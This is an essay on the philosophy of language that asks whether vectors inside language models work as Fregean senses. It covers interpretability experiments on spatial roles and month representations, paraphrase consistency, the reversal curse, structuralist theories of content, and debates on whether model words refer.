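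Musil (2020), in *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, compares the training of word2vec to the philosopher Ernst Tugendhat's definition of truth-value potential. Two expressions have the same truth-value potential if and only if adding the same words to each to form a sentence always gives two sentences that are both true or both false. Tugendhat's definition comes from a paper on *Bedeutung*, Frege's word for reference, and it seems to capture reference better than sense. Leaving belief reports aside, "the morning star" and "the evening star" have the same truth-value potential, because whatever is true of one is true of the other.

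Word2vec would nevertheless give the two phrases different vectors if it treated each as one word, because people use them in different circumstances. People choose one phrase over another partly because of a difference in sense, but also because of habit, register and rhyme.

### Form, sense and referent in the residual stream

Paperno argues that researchers can recover all three of Frege's elements from a transformer's residual stream: the form of an expression, its sense and information about its referent. The case for form is straightforward because the stream starts from tokens and ends in a token prediction. Models that write verse also select a rhyme word before they produce the line that ends with it.

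As evidence for sense, he cites a feature in one of Anthropic's models that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. This shows that the model represents something more abstract than words. But the feature responds to the bridge however a text or picture presents it, as one would expect of information about the referent. Evidence for sense would have to be a component that changes with the presentation even though the bridge stays the same.

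Paperno's evidence for referents is better. When a model processes text in which Alice is in Paris and Bob is in Tokyo, it attaches one marker to both "Alice" and "Paris" and another to both "Bob" and "Tokyo". The markers are vectors that don't correspond to a word or a position in the sentence. If experimenters swap them, the model places Alice in Tokyo. Paperno likens the markers to file cards, one for each thing under discussion.

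Researchers could use these markers to test co-reference directly. They could write a prompt in which Alice's colleagues call her Dr Reed, then give facts about her under both names. If the two names shared a marker but their vectors otherwise differed, the model would have one component for the person and others for the ways of naming her.

Older programs for describing objects separated the choice of object from the choice of description by design. One example, which Paperno describes, is an algorithm that Robert Dale and Ehud Reiter published in 1995. It is given a chosen object and the other objects in view. It goes through properties such as colour and size in a fixed order, keeps each one that rules out at least one of the other objects, and stops when only the chosen object is left. For a red cup next to a blue cup, it selects "red" and "cup", and another program puts these into words.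 On Paperno's reading, the algorithm chooses a sense for a referent that is already fixed. A language model has no separate step of this kind, so researchers have to find out whether it selects the object before the description.

### Swapping the objects or swapping the question

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) studies questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The square is the target, the object to be located, and the triangle is the landmark. The paper's term for the landmark is "reference", which is easy to confuse with Frege's term. Linguists call the target the figure and the landmark the ground.

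Two changes reverse the correct answer:

- In a location swap, the square and the triangle exchange places and the question stays the same.
- In a role reversal, the scene stays the same and the question becomes "Is the green triangle to the left or right of the blue square?"

The team tested ten models that accept both pictures and text, and looked inside three of them (LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral), which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received the scene either as a picture or as a written description. The team also gave the description to the text-only language model that each was built on.

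Song and colleagues stress that a model can answer single questions well and still fail on pairs. LLaVA-1.6 got 88.9% of questions about photographs right, but it got both questions in a role-reversed pair right only 81.0% of the time. That gap is weak evidence of a special difficulty with pairs, because independent errors would already reduce the figure for pairs to about 79%. The text-only models that LLaVA-1.5 is built on provide clearer evidence. They got half the questions about drawn scenes right by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and they never got both questions in a pair right.

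To find where a model keeps an object's location, the team took the vector at the object's name in the question and subtracted the average vector for objects of the same colour and shape. They then averaged the remainders for each location:

ID(left) = average of (vector − average vector for that kind of object), over all objects on the left

In scenes with three objects, the resulting vectors for left, middle and right lay in that order along an axis. The team then tried to swap the objects' locations inside the network without changing the picture or the question. If the square was on the left, they added ID(right) − ID(left) at its name and subtracted it at the triangle's name. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's preferred answer flipped, at the layer where the effect was strongest.

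| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| Written description | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| Written description, text-only model | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random directions of the same length, directions from shuffled labels, and directions from the wrong axis all had much weaker effects. The location vectors therefore causally affect the answer, including in models that received only text about the scene, though the effect is smaller in those models.

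For the roles, the team compared the vector at an object's name when it was the target with the vector at the same name when it was the landmark. They averaged the difference over two phrasings, the second of which mentions the landmark first ("Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?"), so the effect of mention order cancels out. The differences pointed in much the same direction for all objects. Pushing the vectors against this role direction weakened the model's preference for the correct answer more than random pushes did.

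Pushing the vectors along the role direction had the opposite effect. Directions calculated from simple drawings also helped with photographs and descriptions of those photographs. When Pixtral read descriptions, it got both questions of a role-reversed pair right 65.7% of the time, up from 57.8%. This measure improved in all nine combinations of model and input, though some gains were small. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on single questions fell slightly when it read descriptions.

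It is less certain how separate the two kinds of information are. Changing the locations and changing the roles both push the answer between the same two words, so a flipped answer doesn't show which of them an intervention altered. A question with no landmark, such as "Is the blue square on the left side of the picture?", would help. Changing the location vector should flip its answer, but pushing along the role direction should not. In role-reversed pairs, patching the part of the input that shows the scene had no effect, but this isn't evidence of separation. The scene comes before the question, so its vectors are identical in both versions and patching them couldn't have changed the answer.

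The study covers four relations (left, right, above and below), with objects at fixed grid positions and questions built from templates. The patching experiments used only pairs the model answered correctly, so they don't explain the errors. Larger models may work differently.

The models that accept pictures usually did better on written descriptions than the text-only models they were built on. On descriptions of photographs, the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 got 85.2% right and its text-only counterpart got 64.2%. Paperno speculates that learning from pictures improves a model's representation of places and roles even when there is no picture in the input. But the 14-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than its counterpart. The models that accept pictures had also had further training, which could account for part of the difference.

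### Whether a role is a sense

Paperno interprets the case study in Frege's terms. An object's location vector stays the same when the roles are reversed but changes when the scene does, so he counts it as information about the referent. The role direction changes with the roles but not with the scene, and he compares it to a component of the sense.

The comparison has a problem, because exchanging the roles can make a true sentence false. If the square is left of the triangle, the triangle is not left of the square. Frege introduced senses to explain differences that remain when the referents and the truth value stay the same. Replacing "the morning star" with "the evening star" in a simple true statement about Venus never makes it false.

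A fairer comparison is between "The square is left of the triangle" and "The triangle is right of the square", which describe the same arrangement with the roles exchanged. Someone who understands both could hardly accept one and doubt the other, so they don't seem to differ in cognitive significance. Frege similarly held in his *Begriffsschrift* (1879) that "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea" have the same conceptual content, the part of meaning that matters for inference. The two sentences about shapes could still express different thoughts, since this test of accepting one and doubting the other is better at showing difference than sameness, but the role direction alone doesn't establish that they do.

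The role also doesn't help determine which object the question is about. The direction is much the same for squares, triangles and circles, and the words "blue square" pick out the square. A figure/ground role is therefore better described as part of a question's structure than as the sense of an expression in it.

Researchers could still use the method to look for senses. In one of these scenes, "the blue square" and "the object on the left" may refer to the same figure. Researchers could look for a component that differs between the two phrases while the information about which figure they refer to stays the same. Paperno proposes a related experiment in which a model has to describe the same red circle among different objects. If the other objects are squares, "the circle" is enough, but if one of them is a blue circle, the model needs to say "the red circle". Researchers could then check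 whether the model represents the circle's location in earlier layers than its preference for the word "red".

### The same content in different words

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested whether a model answers a question consistently when it is worded differently. They used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still useful. The model first paraphrased or translated each question itself, then answered both versions. A model that has produced a paraphrase should treat it as having the same meaning as the original.

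A model can be consistent but wrong, as when it answers "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German to a question about the capital of Morocco. But a difference in accuracy between the two versions limits consistency. If a model gets 80% of the answers right in one version and 60% in the other, its answers must differ on at least 20% of the questions, so it can be consistent on at most 80%. The team also asked each question twice in identical words to allow for randomness in the model's output.

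When asked about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 gave consistent answers to 88.9% of repeated questions but only 61.5% of paraphrased ones. It named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist of 1988 under one wording of the question and Karin Dedler under another. When it had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, its English and German answers agreed only 51.2% of the time.

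The test measures whether a model recognises the same content in different words, which is closer to tracking reference than to distinguishing senses. The inconsistencies it finds shouldn't be treated as evidence of senses. Ohmer and colleagues say that they use the word "sense" loosely, since two wordings may share a sense in Frege's meaning. A difference in sense should also give a thinker some reason to answer differently. Someone can reasonably say that the evening star is visible at dusk and be unsure about the morning star, but a paraphrase gives no reason to name another skier. Perfect consistency wouldn't rule out senses either, because a person who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus gives the same answers under both names.

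Failures to reverse a statement look more like Frege's puzzle. Berglund and colleagues showed in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". They trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave Hawthorne's name no higher probability than a random name. They also tested GPT-4 on many real celebrities. It was right 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the child. Later models may do better.

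In these cases a model can use a fact when it starts from one expression but not the other. But "A is B" and "B is A" are equally informative, and a person who understands and accepts one cannot rationally doubt the other. The failure therefore seems to come from how training stores facts. The study also found that models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, which fits this explanation.

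### Why different vectors prove little

People use "August" and "the eighth month" in different contexts, so co-occurrence predicts that a model's vectors for the two expressions will differ whether or not the model has senses.

Even simple counts of nearby words can separate two expressions for the same thing. If "August" occurred 30 times near "holiday" and 5 times near "calendar", while "the eighth month" occurred 5 times near "holiday" and 30 times near "calendar", the cosine between the two pairs of counts would be 0.32, an angle of about 71°.

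Differences in word frequency also separate vectors. Baroni and colleagues point out that, when vectors are simple co-occurrence counts, a common word has a longer vector than a rare one, even if both occur near every other word in the same proportions. Estimates for rare expressions are also less reliable. If someone randomly split the occurrences of "August" into two groups and gave each group its own spelling, the two spellings would get slightly different vectors by chance alone.

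"August" and "the eighth month" may also differ in what they refer to. In ordinary text, "the eighth month" often means the eighth month of a pregnancy or of another calendar. If its vector averages over all these uses, comparing it with the vector for "August" would mix differences in presentation with differences in referent.

### Three expressions for August

A decisive experiment would compare "August", "the eighth month" and "the month after July", which refer to the same month but make different facts about it easy to work out.

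| Question | "August" | "The eighth month" | "The month after July" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which month comes just before it? | Recall the order | Find the seventh month | The phrase contains the answer |
| How many months are left in the year? | Recall or count | Subtract 8 from 12 | Find July's number first |
| Is it hot in Rome then? | Recall | Identify the month first | July is a good clue |

The first step is to match frequencies. This isn't possible in an existing model, because "August" is far more common than either phrase, so researchers would have to train a small model from scratch. They would remove uses of "the eighth month" that refer to pregnancies or other calendars. Then, wherever "August" stands alone in the text, they would replace it at random with one of the three expressions, so that each occurs about equally often and in the same kinds of context. They would do the same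 for the other eleven months, which gives 36 expressions.

Counted as whole expressions, the three would then have nearly the same co-occurrence statistics. But "eighth" also occurs near other numbers and "July" near summer words, and this would affect the vectors of the phrases. The second step is therefore to predict each expression's vector from the co-occurrence of the whole expression and of the words in it. Researchers would fit the prediction on eleven months and apply it to August. Since 33 expressions are few for such a fit, it would help to add similar families, such as "Wednesday" and "the day after Tuesday". Subtracting the predicted vector from the actual one gives a remainder:

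remainder = actual vector − vector predicted from co-occurrence

The third step is to patch the model. While it reads a question about "August", researchers replace that word's remainder with the one for "the eighth month". The model should still answer questions about the month's length, weather and holidays correctly for August, which would show that the referent has stayed fixed. It should also become more confident when working out how many months are left in the year. With the remainder for "the month after July", it should improve at naming the previous month instead.

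Three controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first is a random change of the same size. The second is the remainder for "Aug.", which differs from "August" in form but hardly in how it presents the month. The third is the full vector for "April", which should change the answers to every kind of question.

If patching the remainder made the model answer as though the question were about another month, the remainder would carry information about the referent. If nothing changed, the model would not be using it. If the answers stayed right for August but the two kinds of inference shifted as expected, the vectors for co-referring expressions would differ, and the difference would affect the model's inferences. These are two of the three conditions for a mode of presentation. The researchers should also patch the part of the vector that co-occurrence predicts, because differences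 there could affect inference just as much.

This experiment would not test doubt about whether two descriptions pick out the same month, since a model that has learned the calendar has already learned which month August is. An invented calendar could test this. The prompt could say that the month of Tarn is cold and that the fifth month has a festival, without saying which month is the fifth. A rational reader could not tell from this whether Tarn has a festival. The prompt could then add that Tarn is the fifth month. Putting this in the prompt avoids the reversal failures that occur with facts learned in training. If the model concludes that Tarn has a festival only after this addition, the identity was informative for it. Researchers could then check whether "Tarn" and "the fifth month" now share a marker like the one that links Alice to Paris, and whether the rest of their vectors still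 differ.

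## Whether a statistical origin rules out cognitive significance

Suppose researchers ran the experiment with "August", "the eighth month" and "the month after July", and changing part of a vector shifted the model's inferences as predicted. A defender of the deflationary reading could still reply that the vectors came from patterns in text, which don't present anything to anyone. Another experiment of the same kind wouldn't answer her, because she objects to the vectors' origin, whatever their effects.

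### The argument in full

Spelled out, her reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The geometry of a model's vectors is fully derivable from the statistics of its training text.
2. A structure that is fully derivable from text statistics has no significance beyond those statistics.
3. Text statistics do not present anything to a thinker.
4. Therefore the geometry does not present anything to a thinker, and has no cognitive significance.

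Premise 1 is too strong as a general claim. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve of character counts, for example, doesn't follow from how often words occur. But the premise is close to true of the circle of months, which survived the deletion of the month pairs only because the rest of the text had the same seasonal pattern. Premise 3 is plausible, since an unused table of word counts presents nothing to anybody. The argument therefore depends on premise 2, especially on what "significance" means there.

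If it means information, premise 2 is true, and there is a theorem to support it. Let T be the time of year, S the statistics of the text, and V the vectors that training computes from S alone. Write I(T; V) for the mutual information between T and V, which measures how much knowing one reduces our uncertainty about the other. The data-processing inequality then says that

I(T; V) ≤ I(T; S)

No calculation on the text can add information about the seasons that the text didn't already contain.

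Cognitive significance concerns what a thinker can learn, infer or doubt. The numerals "45" in base 10 and "30" in base 15 can be derived from each other, so neither contains information that the other lacks, but they differ in cognitive significance. Frege held that the truths of arithmetic follow from logic and still extend our knowledge. A structure can therefore be fully derivable from something else and still differ from it in cognitive significance, which makes Premise 2 false on the reading that the conclusion needs.

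A more modest argument survives. If the circle of months would appear whether or not a model has modes of presentation, then finding the circle shouldn't make anyone more confident that it has them. In terms of probability, the ratio

P(circle | modes of presentation) / P(circle | no modes of presentation)

is close to 1, and multiplying our prior odds by 1 leaves them where they were. This is a good reason not to cite the circle as evidence for senses, but it gives no evidence against them.

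### Three replies to premise 2

Most people first reply that a thing's origin doesn't settle its function. The parcel clerk's wall of cards came entirely from counting, and she still used it to route parcels. Similarly, some models use a number helix to add, whatever produced its periods.

But a system's history does sometimes determine its function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in holding that a system's tasks depend on the process that made its behaviour stable. A frog has the habit of snapping at small dark flying things because they were usually flies. Its task is therefore to catch flies, and it fails if it catches something else that is small and dark. In its first stage of training, a language model only has to predict the next token, and nothing in that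 process rewards having a way of thinking about August.

This counter-reply is fair, but it is about what training rewards, while premise 2 is about where the data come from, and these can differ. As Williams points out, many models go through a further stage of training in which people rate their answers for qualities such as honesty, so the meaning of the answers affects the training. Even a model that only predicts text might do so using facts about the world. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes.

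Theories that tie meaning to use support a more direct reply. If an expression's sense consists in how people use it, its sense should show in patterns of use. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, describes distributional semantics, whose advocates adopt the working hypothesis that a word's distribution across a large body of text can represent its meaning. Block (1986) defended conceptual-role semantics, a relative of functionalism in the philosophy of mind. On this kind of theory, an expression's meaning depends on the part it plays in a person's reasoning, perception and action.

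However, the two approaches mean different things by "use". "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts, near words such as "water" and "weather", but someone who learns that the water is hot can conclude that it isn't cold. Words with similar distributions can therefore have opposed roles in inference. A word's distribution is at best evidence of its role, and a model would have to compute with that evidence for anything in the model to have the role.

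In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reject the theory even for people. They argue that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, but its role in inference need not. Someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous will infer danger from "brown cow", though not from "brown" or "cow". So the reply from use will persuade only those who already accept a use theory. It does at least show that premise 2 isn't neutral, since accepting it means rejecting every theory on which patterns of use can constitute sense.

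The remaining reply is that the statistics and the facts may share a cause, such as the time of year, which links snow with January both in the world and in print. Similarly, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and tends to bring a storm, so the needle carries information about the storm even though the pressure fully explains its position. The circle can therefore come from the text and also be about the seasons.

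Williams mentions a difficulty for any account that links words to things through such causes. People constantly write about what is absent, past, possible or fictional, so a word's occurrence is a poor sign that the thing is nearby. Averaging over billions of words may reduce this problem for snow and January, which occur together in most years and in many texts. But a match with the world may also be a side effect of a match with the text, and averaging doesn't help with this subtler problem.

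Williams's example is a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who compared three language models' vectors for colour words with a standard map of how colours look to people. The two arrangements were modestly but significantly alike. The models may have used only the similarity between their vectors and the way people write about colours, and not the further similarity to the colours themselves. A shared cause would explain why both similarities exist, but not which of them the models use.

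### When a correspondence carries content

A structural correspondence pairs the parts of one thing with the parts of another so that relations among the first match relations among the second. For example, distances between dots on a map match distances between towns. Several theories of mental representation hold that such a correspondence can make an inner state be about something, as long as the system exploits the correspondence. Artiga (2026) calls this view structuralism. Its supporters think map-like representations are quite different from detectors, which only respond when something is present.

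The standard example is a rat's place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly, so the connections between cells match the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal. If the connections matched the layout less well, the rat would take worse routes.

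The requirement of use exists because correspondences are easy to find. Williams divides it into two questions. The first, causal sensitivity, is whether later processing responds to the inner relations. In Shea's example, differences in shade among someone's neurons might match relations among things around her, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades, so they represent nothing. The second, success relevance, is whether the system does better at its task because the match is good. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its states, their match with the asteroids would not affect how well it caught flies.

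We therefore have to settle what a model's task is before we can say what it represents. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail if its task were to name the capital, but succeed if its task were to predict what people write. Williams argues that a model that has only learned to predict text has the second task. If later training rewarded accurate answers, the model's task may be to name the capital.

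He also proposes an experiment to separate the two correspondences. In text, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the pattern of capitals differs from the pattern of word pairs. Researchers could adjust the vectors at one layer to fit either the capitals or the word pairs better, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance at its task. The correspondence with the larger effect would be more likely to be the one the model exploits.

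In a 2023 experiment, Chen, Gan and colleagues moved two models' internal vectors for cities toward or away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming each city's country, while moving them closer helped a little. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had only learned to predict text, and because they made no comparable change to how well the vectors fit word statistics. A vector that moves away from a city's true coordinates may also move away from the words that usually accompany the city's name.

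"May" would be a good test for the months, because its raw word counts pull its vector away from the circle, while the calendar puts it between April and June. Researchers could move the vector toward each position while the model answers questions about months, and see which change improves its answers more.

On this account, the shapes in language models differ in what they represent. Claude 3.5 Haiku's curve of character counts is the clearest case of an exploited correspondence, because the model's line breaks depend on it. It is also easy to identify what the curve represents, because characters and lines are part of the text. The order of the months on their circle is a weaker case, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't use that order when it adds months. The model may still exploit the simpler fact that different positions correspond to different months.

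Exploitation is about what a structure represents, which is closer to reference than to sense. But it leaves room for sense, because two structures can correspond to the same thing in different ways. A street map and a railway diagram can both show a city's central station, though the map is better for walking there and the diagram for counting stops. A visitor with both might not realise that the two dots mark the same station, and could learn something by finding out. If a model exploited two structures for one referent and could fail to connect them, it would have something very like two modes of presentation.

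### Meaning as a position in a space

Some theorists have gone further and identified the content of a state with its position among other states. In neuroscience, Kriegeskorte and Kievit write in *Representational geometry* (2013) that the geometry of points in a brain region's activity space "defines the nature of the representation". Paul Churchland had earlier proposed a similar view of meaning, called state-space semantics. One of his examples is a space of faces whose axes stand for features such as nose width. Each face is a point, and similar faces are close together.

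Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that similarity cannot serve as a theory of meaning. "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If "is dead" stood for a range of properties similar to being dead, the range might include being in a coma on one's deathbed, and the sentence could then be true before Nixon died. Similarity is also not transitive. A cat resembles a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard resembles an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat does not resemble an explosion. Finally, small differences can matter a great deal. A landscape with a tiger in it looks much like one without, but a large part of a mind's function is to tell them apart.

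Fodor and Lepore also ask what gives the axes their meaning. If a point represents an apple partly because it lies far along an axis for redness, something must make that axis stand for redness. Placing redness in a further space raises the same question about that space's axes. They report that Churchland later appealed to causal links between the axis and red things. They reply that a concept such as DOG could then get its meaning directly from a causal link with dogs, and its position in the space would be unnecessary.

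Comparing people raises another problem. Suppose you and I have similar ideas of Nebraska, but you know how far it is from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has an axis that mine lacks, and the theory doesn't determine whether our concepts are similar. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* discusses this as "the collateral information problem" and attributes it to how little people's histories can have in common.

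*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) compares two networks by giving them the same inputs, measuring the distance between every pair of resulting points in each network, and correlating the two lists of distances. The networks can have different numbers of neurons, and their axes don't need to be interpreted. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling either space doesn't change the correlation.

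To try it out, they trained small networks to sort 627 measurements of coloured samples into five colours. Each network received the measurements in one of four codes, which included decimals and binary numbers. Networks trained on the same code developed very similar internal distances, with correlations above 0.87. Across three of the codes, correlations between networks were still above 0.8. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the inputs in those three codes were already alike, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1, and all the networks had to learn the same five labels. Networks trained on the fourth code, whose inputs were almost unrelated to the others, matched the rest somewhat less well.

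Churchland considered this a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answers a question about brains, not about meaning. An axis in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces is the activity of one neuron, whereas an axis in a semantic space stands for a property such as redness. Even if your space contained an exact copy of mine, our concepts could differ. Suppose we agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but you also think rocks are more alive than turtles. Our ideas of a rock match on every axis we share, but it would be odd to say we think of rocks in the same way.

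Laakso and Cottrell showed that one can compare two geometries without interpreting their axes, and researchers now do this routinely with language models and brains. But matching distances don't by themselves show that two systems share content, or even that they work the same way. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that a popular method of comparing brains and networks by their geometry can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For instance, two language models could have identical circles of months even if one adds months by rotating the circle and the other converts them to numbers first.

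The objection about similarity is the most serious for Frege's purposes. His puzzle depends on whether two expressions have the same sense, but the distance between their vectors gives only a degree of similarity. If A has the same sense as B, and B as C, then A must have the same sense as C. A distance threshold for sameness can't guarantee this, because A and C could be too far apart even when both are within the threshold of B. A theory of modes of presentation needs some further fact about the vectors, such as whether swapping them changes what the model infers.

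### Twelve months and one morning star

Frege introduced senses to explain how a true identity statement, which concerns only one thing, can be informative. The circle of months relates twelve different things. "August is September" is false, so the distance between those two months cannot provide that explanation. The same holds for the number helix and the sphere of the night sky. This objection applies however the shapes arose and however much the model uses them.

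The best reply is that a name can have a sense even if no other name refers to the same thing. Frege thought this was true of ordinary names. Pairs of names for the same thing are useful as evidence because they can reveal a difference in sense. August's place between July and September could therefore be part of how a model presents August, even though comparing "August" with "September" couldn't show this, since they name different months.

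The reply succeeds only if August's place on the circle is specific to one way of thinking about August. If "August" and "the eighth month" led a model to the same point on the circle and the same inferences, the point would identify the month without presenting it in any particular way. If "August" led to the circle but "the eighth month" led straight to the number 8, the circle would be specific to one presentation. Unlike a plot of the twelve month names, the experiment on co-referring expressions could distinguish these cases.

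### Twenty-four ways to label a circle

If twelve evenly spaced dots on a circle stand for the months in calendar order, but the names have been erased, January could go on any of the twelve dots. February must go next to it, on either side, and every other month then has only one possible place. The distances between months are the same in all 12 × 2 = 24 labellings, so the shape alone cannot determine which dot is August.

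The circle still rules out nearly all of the 12!, or 479,001,600, ways to assign the month names to the points. But for a vector to help determine which month is meant, something other than the circle must also contribute.

The mathematician Max Newman made a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we may choose any relation we like, we can arrange any twelve objects in a circle, so when we learn that they have this structure, we learn only that there are twelve of them. Williams cites Newman as an early source of the worry that structural matches are too easy to find. The objection about labels is weaker than Newman's because it takes the relation as given, namely closeness in the calendar, though this still leaves 24 possible labellings. If the relation is left open, the dots could equally be the hours on a clock or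 the notes of the chromatic scale.

One answer is to add other words. The months in a model's space are near some words and far from others, and these links break the symmetry:

| What we know about the dots | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| There are twelve, in some relation or other | 479,001,600 |
| They form an even circle in calendar order | 24 |
| "Christmas" is closest to December's dot | 2 |
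| "Halloween" is closest to October's dot | 1 |

"Christmas" identifies December but leaves open which way round the year goes. "Halloween" settles the direction.

Even without the names in the vocabulary, the arrangement of vectors seems in practice to have few symmetries. This helps answer the objection that the argument assumes we already know which vectors belong to "Christmas" and "Halloween". Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word spaces of two languages, without telling the software which words match. That method would fail if a vocabulary's shape looked much the same under many relabellings.

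Small asymmetries within the circle can help for the same reason. Real months are not evenly spaced, and the later components add uneven bends, so the circle rotated by one month doesn't quite match the original. But these irregularities would help fix the referent only if they were stable and later layers responded to them, and the model might treat them as noise.

The most effective answer appeals to the vectors' connections to inputs and outputs. A language model reaches August's vector by reading the token "August" and can later produce that token, so its months are never just twelve unlabelled dots. Laakso and Cottrell also depend on such connections, since they label each point by the input that caused it. To see how much these connections matter, suppose network B places each month where network A places the following one. The distances between months are the same in both networks,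 so Laakso and Cottrell's measure would give a perfect score of 1. But if we joined A's later layers to B's vectors, those layers would treat every month as the next one.

These answers defeat the objection if the aim is to match a vector with a word. Matching a vector with a month is harder, because "August", "Christmas" and the tokens at both ends are all words. Newman's objection applies again here. Even a perfectly rigid arrangement of words could correspond to many arrangements of things, so something outside the geometry must connect the words to the world.

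### Fodor's inner symbols

In Fodor's own theory, that outside connection alone fixes a concept's content. The concept DOG means dogs because of how it relates to dogs, whatever else the thinker believes. Stainton and Viger (2000) describe this theory as atomism in their review of his book *Concepts*.

Fodor still needed modes of presentation to explain Frege's puzzle, and in *Concepts* (1998) he located them in the head. If a sense were an abstract object, as Frege thought, a person might grasp the same sense in two ways, and the puzzle would arise again. Fodor therefore treated a mode of presentation as a vehicle, a state that carries a content. The vehicles for Hesperus and Phosphorus are like two words in an inner language that have the same content but differ in the role each plays in the thinker's mental processes.

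This explains how Fodor could deny that a role in thought is meaning and still use roles to distinguish modes of presentation. It also makes the origin of embeddings irrelevant to whether they are modes of presentation. Two words can have the same referent whether their spellings come from Latin or from a printer's mistake. Similarly, if a model's vectors for "the morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus but affect its inferences differently, they are two modes of presentation, even if they are derived entirely from word counts.

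On Fodor's view, the geometry loses its special status. Suppose a system gave each name a random code, stored some facts under the code for Hesperus and others under the code for Phosphorus, and only later learned that the two were one planet. It could have two modes of presentation without any circles or parallelograms. A shape would matter only if the system's processing depended on it. This undermines the deflationary argument and the enthusiasm for circles equally.

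It is also hard to tell when a model uses the same vehicle twice. In an inner language, the symbol for red in the thought "that's red" should recur in "I have decided to paint the cat red". Fodor and Lepore claimed in 1999 that no known network met this condition. The full vector at a token doesn't recur, because it changes with every prompt, but part of it may. In Llama-3.1-8B, researchers could copy just the month from one question into another, so at least in these questions the model has something reusable that stands for the month. A part like this is a better candidate for Fodor's vehicle than the whole vector or the circle it lies on.

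### Whether a model's words refer

A mode of presentation is normally a presentation of something. Frege allowed exceptions such as the name "Odysseus", but if none of a model's words referred to anything, it would be strange to ask how the model presents August. In 2020, Bender and Koller questioned whether a model's words refer, using a thought experiment about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns to imitate the islanders' messages perfectly, but has never seen a coconut and cannot connect the word "coconut" with one.

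Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, replies that this makes reference too demanding. On Kripke's view of names, a speaker who knows almost nothing about a thing can still refer to it by joining a chain of earlier uses of its name. Koch argues that training on human text lets a model join such a chain too, so the names it produces refer to the same things as they do in that text. He extends the argument to what he calls paradigm terms, and he assumes throughout that models have no mental states.

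To join a chain, a speaker must usually intend to use the name as others did, which is a problem for a machine without intentions. According to Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, one option Koch considers is that a speaker need only have no intention to use the name differently. Green finds that too weak. If someone who had just talked about "Obama" told us she hadn't meant to refer to anybody, we would begin to doubt that she had referred to anybody.

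Green's own argument doesn't rely on intentions. Suppose he utters the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means. As long as he is sensitive to its grammar, for example by recognising which word is the verb, his utterance still means that the dog barks, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would not form words. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings.

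Søgaard thinks that all language models have both inferential semantics, the relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, the relations between text and the world. Other writers have held that models have neither, that they have only the first, or that only chatbots trained on human feedback have both. For Søgaard, reference comes partly from the structure of a model's internal states and partly from the chains of communication that link it to human speakers. He suggests that internal structure may be the more natural source of reference for colour words, and chains of communication for proper names.

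He objects to the view that only chatbots' words refer, because if one of two identical models went through feedback training that happened to change nothing, its words would refer and its twin's would not. This is less absurd than he suggests, since two indistinguishable banknotes can differ in origin, one printed by the mint and the other by a forger. As he recognises, his evidence from aligned word spaces is also limited. It supports what he calls weak reference, a match with some other representation of the world, such as another language or a set of images, but doesn't by itself establish reference to the world.

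Koch and Green each make a reasonable case that the word "August" in a model's output refers to August, but neither argument depends on how the model represents the month. Both arguments would apply equally to a model with randomly placed vectors, provided it had learned from human text and produced grammatical sentences. Green's example shows how little this kind of reference requires. Someone who repeats "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it has used a word for dogs, but has no way of thinking of dogs as what that word stands for.
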